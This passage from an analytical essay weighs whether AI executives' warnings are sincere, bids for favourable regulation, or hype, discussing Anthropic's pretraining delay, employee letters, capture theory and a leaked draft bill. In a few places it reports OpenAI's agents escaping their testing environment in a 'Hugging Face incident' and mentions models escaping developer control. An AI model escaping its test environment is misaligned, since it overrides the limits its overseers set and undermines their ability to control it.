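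That is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one against the suspicion that warnings benefit particular firms. Nvidia sells chips across the industry and has little to gain from frightening its customers, whereas a company that sells the most capable models might gain from seeming both powerful and responsible.

### The six-week delay

Actions are a better test, and Anthropic has taken several. *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. Only selected partners got access, so Anthropic presumably gave up some sales.

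On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

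Anthropic held back a training run for six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic continued its other research.

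The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept to it while AI sped up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not an independent check. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

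These figures estimate how much time the world gains from the delay, so they do not settle whether the delay was a costly signal. A signal is costly if the sender loses something by sending it, whether or not anyone else benefits. Here the world's gain and the company's loss are related, though, because a company whose research continues almost on schedule has probably not lost much of its lead.

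Investors do not seem to have expected a heavy loss either. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The delay did not necessarily cause the rise, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) also records a rise of about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay came out.

Anthropic could also fake a pause in pretraining, since outsiders cannot see its training schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who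 could check whether a pause was real.

On balance, the delay is real but weak evidence that the company cares about more than its reputation. Transferring staff was probably the biggest sacrifice, because few people can do this work, but a secure and well-behaved model is also easier to sell. A newly listed company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. A longer delay would be much stronger evidence if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

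### Beliefs that came before the companies

The fourth premise is largely true of the best-known insiders who have warned about AI. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Neither could have been promoting his company's products, which did not exist yet.

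However, insiders who believed early on that AI was dangerous may still have had a financial interest in it. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman predicted that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. He evidently saw no conflict between fearing the technology and investing in it.

Founders' views can also change once they have a company. By November 2023 Altman was saying he did not think we would all go extinct, and Lovely observed that Amodei, too, had started to emphasise the benefits as Anthropic grew. Lovely attributed this mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allowed that their opinions might have changed. If commercial pressure makes executives quieter, the warnings they still give deserve more weight. But by late 2026 both men were warning of the dangers again, even though their companies were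 far richer, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether executives speak for the people who know the technology

An executive's warning would carry more weight if the people who do the technical work agreed with it. In the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

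In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the statement's list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Many signatories have first-hand knowledge, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the signatories were self-selected, nearly half worked for Anthropic, and some were recruiters or sales staff. Amodei also signed, so the statement is not independent support for his views.

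The signatories also disagreed about the size of the danger. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction at about 40%, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thought that with "even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well.

One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining and had spent three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

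Giving up a job at a leading AI company takes more sacrifice than most ways of signaling concern, and nobody can fake it. The day after Coxon warned of the danger, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about it. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Coxon left but Hubinger stayed, so insiders who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether their employer is reducing or increasing it.

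AI researchers in general worry about other things. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries and across industry, academia and government, "What worries you most about AI?" They could answer in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports these shares:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
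| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in academia. This is good evidence that executives who talk about extinction do not speak for the field. The survey asked what worried researchers most, so it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss the possibility of extinction. Someone who feared both unemployment and extinction might well have mentioned unemployment. "Malicious use" could also include the biological attacks that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. Karanam gives no response rate, and the survey came before the Hugging Face incident.

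The group an official should listen to depends on the subject. Employees of frontier companies have seen models that most of those 4,000 researchers have not, so they can better describe what the newest systems can do. But they also chose to work at companies that expect AI to become extremely powerful, and they have no special knowledge of misinformation or unemployment.

### Why worried companies do not stop

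According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), one of the first criticisms of the July statement was that executives who really believed their warnings could in theory stop building the technology themselves, instead of asking Washington to halt the industry's work.

The usual reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, defends Anthropic with an illustrative example in which the chance of a good outcome is 80% if a careful company gets there first, but only 60% if a rival does. If the careful company stops and the rival carries on, that chance falls by 20 percentage points.

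This reply is coherent, but it depends on who supplies the numbers. Every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all do, they will all race while believing they are right to.

It also assumes that stopping would not influence anyone else. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma, because one laboratory stopping makes it easier for others to stop. To extend the example, suppose a joint halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping first would then be the better choice if the rival were more than 57% likely to follow. If the technology were more dangerous, so that even the careful company had only a 65% chance of success, a chance of about one in seven that the rival would follow would be enough. Irving accepts that the answer depends on the level of danger, and thinks it is already high enough. Mowshowitz disagreed,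 but less confidently than he had two weeks earlier.

In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their companies had promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its ability to scale up models outstripped its safety procedures, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar commitments in 2025. Anthropic later amended a core safety principle as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that only Anthropic can judge.

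The dilemma is a much better excuse for not stopping altogether than for not slowing down. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. A company that sincerely believes it is trapped should want rules that bind it and its rivals equally, and inspectors who can tell whether anyone is cheating.

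## The view that warnings are bids for favourable rules

A rule that binds every company equally can still hurt some far more than others. Critics on both the right and the left think AI executives know this and warn legislators of catastrophe to get rules that suit their own companies. The charge is usually called regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to favour the regulated industry over the public interest.

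### Capture from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public from them. In his account, the state offers industries benefits, including protection from new competitors, in exchange for votes and money. The Civil Aeronautics Board became a favourite example. It began deciding which airlines could fly which US routes in 1938, and admitted no new major carriers in forty years.

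Stigler's theory works well for rules that keep newcomers out. It is less useful for explaining an industry that wants no rules, or a good rule that an industry happens to like. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss addressed both problems in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Carpenter used the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens regulation. The book also set a higher standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended that shift and acted to bring it about.

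By that standard, an executive who asks for a licensing agency and doesn't get one hasn't captured anything. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a similar definition in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), under which capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public. They note that most people who talk about capture in AI mean only Stigler's version, and that some companies allege capture when doing so seems to serve their interests.

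### How a cost can become an advantage

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. For example, if every AI developer kept a quarter of its sales as profit, a law making each one pay $20 million a year for outside audits would take a larger share of profit from developers with smaller sales.

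| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before audits | $2.5 billion | $12.5 million |
| Cost of audits | $20 million | $20 million |
| Audits as a share of sales | 0.2% | 40% |
| Profit after audits | $2.48 billion | Loss of $7.5 million |

The small developer closes, but the large one needs more than $80 million in new sales to come out ahead. If ten small developers closed and it picked up a fifth of their combined $500 million in sales, it would earn an extra $25 million, which is more than its $20 million cost. If it picked up only a tenth, it would have done better to oppose the law. Whether a large company gains from a fixed cost therefore depends on how much business its small rivals have.

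The design of the law matters just as much. If it exempted developers with sales below $500 million, the large company would pay for audits and gain nothing. Liability for harm also works differently, because a company whose product is used more widely can expect more claims. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, makes this contrast and points out that Amodei's essay on pacing asks for audits but does not mention product liability. (Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. The arithmetic is the same whoever wrote it.)

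Critics also accuse the companies of wanting a cartel. Companies that agreed to slow down together could each spend less on racing the others. They would profit even if they had no small rivals, so an exemption for start-ups would not prevent such an agreement.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. They did not need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made money for the bootleggers.

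The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI suppliers and protected them from start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. He expected the bootleggers to get the regulation they wanted.

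The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers fits AI executives awkwardly because one person can be both. Someone who has feared AI for a decade and now owns a large share of an AI company has a Baptist's sincere concern and a bootlegger's financial interest, and may not know which made a particular proposal attractive.

### Critics who want different things

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator, said at a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the heads of companies already ahead in AI often warned of its terrible dangers and asked for quick regulation. He worried that the rules would help those companies and not consumers. Republicans were not united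 on this, as Josh Hawley had joined Richard Blumenthal in 2023 to propose a licensing body much like the one Altman wanted.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has made this accusation most forcefully. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks replied that they were free to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability.

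Sacks doubts the warnings as well as the remedies. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". That claim would need good evidence, since Coxon publicly accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and it would be odd for a company to arrange such an accusation two months before it sells shares to the public.

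Critics on the left make a similar case about motives. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, argues that people are now so wary of AI that technology executives can no longer oppose all regulation. Their next best move, she says, is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

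Karpf thinks Amodei's fear is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing safety, but this did not satisfy everyone either. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast both companies are spending money.

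Sacks and Karpf agree that Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic, although only Karpf grants that the fear behind them is real. Sacks also questions whether METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as a possible monitor, is independent of Anthropic. Karpf cites a similar criticism by the writer SE Gyges, who adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Karpf and Sacks disagree mainly about what should happen next. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Sacks wants companies to take responsibility for their own products, under pressure from customers and the courts.

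Sacks and Karpf disagree less than their language suggests. In a Bloomberg interview, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), Sacks agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and a favourite of the left, that AI companies should face product liability. Karpf also cites Khan with approval. Sacks called transparency and audit standards a good idea too, provided the auditors were truly independent. The two still disagree about how closely the government should supervise these companies before anyone gets hurt.

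Sacks worries that Anthropic will get rules heavy enough to crush start-ups, while Karpf worries that the rules will be too light to restrain Anthropic. Proof that Amodei acted entirely out of self-interest would not settle policy, because it would not show which of them was right. The accusers also have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Sacks has invested in them too.

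### What interviews and news articles show

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academia in 10.

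This supports the idea that companies try to influence what officials discuss, but the experts mostly did not have warnings in mind. They described companies arguing that regulation would mean losing the race with China or sacrificing innovation to safety, and publishing their own safety policies, which regulators might then adopt as a template. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, which is the kind of capture Carpenter describes rather than Stigler's.

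Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and at least two had doubts. An economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A think-tank executive said AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has reported profitable quarters and sold shares to the public. A former congressional staffer came closer to the critics' view, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up. Karpf makes the same complaint about Anthropic and testing.

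The figure of 15 may overstate how many experts would have named agenda-setting unprompted, because the interviewer showed them a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. Their answers are also opinions about influence rather than observations of it. Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured US policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 patterns, such as lobbying, officials moving to jobs in industry, and companies disregarding existing law, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles sampled from periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves.

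The team also recorded the stories that companies and governments told to justify these practices. The most common, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. None of the 11 recurring stories was a warning that AI is dangerous. The most common story gives governments a reason to hold back, which is the opposite of what a danger warning does. If the AI industry has a usual way of seeking favourable rules, these findings suggest that it is to argue for less regulation.

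However, the study could have missed warnings. The annotators were looking for stories that justify capture, and an executive who asks for regulation may not seem to be doing that, though they may have filed some warnings under "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. The sample also ends in March 2025, before the warnings of 2026.

News coverage is a poor record of private influence. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles that researchers had collected but only 3% of those from Reuters. Companies presumably lobbied no less in the weeks that Reuters covered, so the gap probably reflects what was reported. A chief executive's speech at a summit is reported the same day, but a private meeting is reported only if somebody leaks it.

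The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped the cases they could not agree on. More importantly, the 249 instances are reports of tactics, and Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not address causes or regulatory outcomes. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, the study therefore describes attempts at capture more than capture itself.

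### Telling self-interest from sincerity

Kak's argument can explain why an industry that usually opposes rules might start asking for them. But to be testable, it has to predict something a sincere executive would not do.

A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs can be expected to oppose exemptions for small developers, whereas one worried about the most powerful models would have little reason to. Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But in October 2026 Politico revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Sacks objected that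 this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Sacks has a point about the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold would take about 7 million hours of one chip's time. At $2 an hour, that comes to around $14 million, which many start-ups could raise and which is far less than the cost of a billion-dollar training run. A fixed threshold also covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Even so, a generous exemption would be weak evidence of sincerity, because a company worried about competition from Meta or Google would lose very little by exempting start-ups.

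Support for rules that bind the speaker is better evidence that a warning is sincere, but only if the rules would change what the speaker does. A company that already pays for outside testing loses almost nothing when the law requires it. Anthropic would send a much stronger signal by supporting a rule that would have stopped one of its own releases, or one that made it pay for harm its models cause.

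Researchers can also compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. The leaked draft allows an unusually direct comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

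An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented proposals the company had been promoting since June. Its structure broadly matches those proposals, with outside evaluators and a government power to block releases. But in his June essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to act on any risk it judged unacceptable in four areas, and one of them, automated AI research, is not among the grounds that Politico described, so the private draft was narrower than the public proposal. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" after the leak and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

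Sacks thinks the draft covers too many companies, and Hashim thinks it gives the government too little power. Both could be right, and such a law would suit a large company well, since small rivals would have to pay for evaluations while the government could rarely block the large company's models. But a sincere company that expected Congress to reject anything stronger might have written much the same bill, so we can't tell from the text alone which explanation is correct.

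A company's response to amendments would be better evidence of its motives. Legislators could exempt small developers, have the government choose and pay the evaluators, add liability for harm, and make it easier to block a release. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would then have little reason to keep supporting the bill.

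## The view that warnings advertise the technology and narrow the debate

A warning can help an AI company even if no law follows from it. Some critics think talk of catastrophe advertises AI, because a machine that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful. Some also think it draws officials' attention away from harm AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers.

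In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that stories about superintelligence justify "astronomical valuations" for companies without steady profits, and that they reduce an Amazon warehouse worker's life under algorithmic surveillance to "background noise". These two claims need different evidence. Whether fear advertises AI depends on what customers and investors believe, while whether it crowds out other problems depends on how officials spend their time and money. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a warning could attract investors without taking up any of a committee's time.

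### Criti-hype and deep hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. The critic believes the maker's boasts but objects to what they promise. Vinsel was complaining about critics, but Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to people who predict disaster "when they’re selling something".

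*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes how criti-hype could lead to bad law. Its example is software that supposedly recognises emotions, which the paper calls "Impossible AI" because people do not show emotions uniformly. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in public. If Congress had responded by banning it at protests, employers could have kept using it on job applicants, and its makers could have cited the ban as proof that it works. The paper treats Merkley's fear as a "wishful worry", the historian David Brock's phrase for "problems that it would be nice to have".

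The argument that warnings advertise the technology is a good one if the product does not work, but if it does, people who describe its dangers may be right. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay by critics of the industry, defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and argues that using the word mixes up technical questions with political ones. Face recognition, for example, would alarm anyone who objects to mass surveillance even if it never made a mistake.

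Belsunces Gonçalves introduced the term "deep hype" for claims that nobody can check yet. Ordinary hype leads fairly soon to a product that either works or disappoints. With deep hype, the promise is to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so investors never have to be disappointed and can stay excited for much longer.

AGI is the main example. Belsunces Gonçalves lists four uncertainties about the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and whether it will make money. Five more concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness on these points lets promoters change a promise without breaking it. According to reports Belsunces Gonçalves cites, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion rather than by a measure of intelligence.

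On this account, fear of AI makes executives look like guardians of humanity and creates a market for protection. Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, offers an identity and financial system for the age of AI, so he is selling a remedy for a problem that OpenAI helps to create.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come to a similar view of the academic literature. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and concluded that such futures "can neither be proven or disproven". Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure. But the review covers only papers collected in September 2024 and excludes blogs, books and company reports, where much of the debate takes place. Amodei's recent warnings are mostly about hacking, biological weapons and agents that escape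 their tests, and people can check at least some of those warnings.

### Forecasts that people called hype

By December 2026 some of the claims that critics had dismissed were true. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the Commission used to expect AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Scientists and campaigners accused her of overhyping AI (Bareis, *Ask Me Anything*, 2026). Her forecast was a good one, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

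The proof also counts against a premise that many critics share. Leach (2026) writes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that AI models copy existing knowledge instead of producing any. That view was common in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with a model producing a proof that nobody had written before.

In 2023 Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". At least one such scenario occurred when OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment in the Hugging Face incident. The incident supports warnings about loss of control in a test much more than warnings about extinction, because the agents did not threaten anyone's survival.

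Other forecasts have come partly true. Altman predicted in January 2025 that AI agents would soon join the workforce. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

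It is still unclear whether AI could help people make biological weapons, the danger Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about those models and those novices, but the models were more than a year old by late 2026, and the trial did not test how much AI can help a trained biologist.

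Forecasts about AGI fit the idea of deep hype best. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or much later, a prediction that almost no date could refute. Altman said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and even 2,000 days from then would be March 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more precise in 2011, when he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but a single outcome cannot show that a 50% forecast was wrong. Forecasts that AI will cause human extinction could never be confirmed, because no one would survive to do so.

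The charge that executives exaggerate what AI can do is much weaker than it was in 2023, though it still has some force against predictions that come without defined terms or a date.

### Whether fear sells

A warning can be accurate and still advertise the technology, so the success of some forecasts doesn't show whether fear attracted money or customers. Tech Policy Press' *As the AI Bubble Deflates* describes stories about existential risk as another form of hype. Its title, from 2024, looks premature, since investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026. But their enthusiasm could have come from the warnings, the products or both.

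The excitement about AI in 2023 seems easier to explain by a chatbot that anyone could try than by that year's open letters, which came later. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January, and ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development followed in March, and the statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war came out in May. (Belsunces Gonçalves dates the pause letter to six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but it came almost eight weeks before.) However, Altman and Musk had already been warning about AI for years, so their earlier warnings may have contributed to the excitement.

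Bareis studied company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. In Bareis's account, the chatbot hype had four ingredients: talk of the apocalypse, the presentation of chatbots as sources of knowledge, panic about their uncanny behaviour, and the spectacle of a battle between technology giants. Bareis acknowledges that the study includes no figures on investment or share prices, so it is good evidence that frightening claims made news, but not that they raised money.

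In experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), some participants saw headlines about AI catastrophes and others saw no headlines. Those who read about catastrophes rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This supports the idea that warnings make AI seem more powerful, at least in a harmful way, but it doesn't show that readers thought AI more useful or wanted to buy it. One experiment also asked how powerful people thought AI was and how they felt about it. Their answers would be more relevant to the critics' point, but the article's main text doesn't report them.

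### The comparison with tobacco

The worry that talk of existential risk crowds out other concerns about AI is older than the current boom, and it became a standard objection to such talk after ChatGPT came out. A 2023 essay in Noema warned that discussing existential risk could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, presents the distraction as a business strategy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) opens with a meeting of the heads of American cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientists were finding that smoking was harmful, and the executives decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that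 AI executives are doing something new by volunteering warnings of future dangers so terrible that present ones look small, and by implying that only they can control the technology. Even the nuclear industry, Kayser-Bril writes, always played down its risks.

The evidence for this comparison is much thinner for AI than for tobacco. Lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release internal documents, so historians know a good deal about what the executives intended. Kayser-Bril has no such documents about AI, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was effective than that they agreed on it in secret. AI companies also still use the older tactic of disputing evidence of harm. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

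Kayser-Bril also argues from the timing of official statements. Official documents such as those from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed only proven risks. In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules designed by American companies, and a few months after that she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

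This argument has some problems. The White House's October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* did mention the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control, though it concluded that the fear should have little effect on policy at the time. AI also improved greatly between 2021 and 2023, which gave officials a reason to revise their lists whatever executives said. And people who wanted a weaker AI Act had a more obvious argument, that regulation stifles innovation, which was the most common story in the news articles Birhane and colleagues studied.

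The essay's precedent is weaker still. Kayser-Bril writes that Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, in 2013 to block California's planned high-speed train, and that "the trick worked again" ten years later. But whatever Musk intended, he did not stop the railway, which California began building in 2015.

Not everyone in the industry warned of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), who examine popular arguments against taking existential risk seriously, list Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Meta in 2023, among those who say the subject distracts from current issues. If the industry benefited from that distraction, Clegg was arguing against the interests of one of its largest companies.

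Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more careful case in an earlier AlgorithmWatch paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object to reasoning that lets those risks outweigh everything else. By this reasoning, a policy with a 1% chance of saving ten trillion future people has an expected benefit of 100 billion lives, more than any policy that affects only the eight billion people alive today could achieve. They argue that the 1% in such calculations is a personal judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss, so the precision is false.

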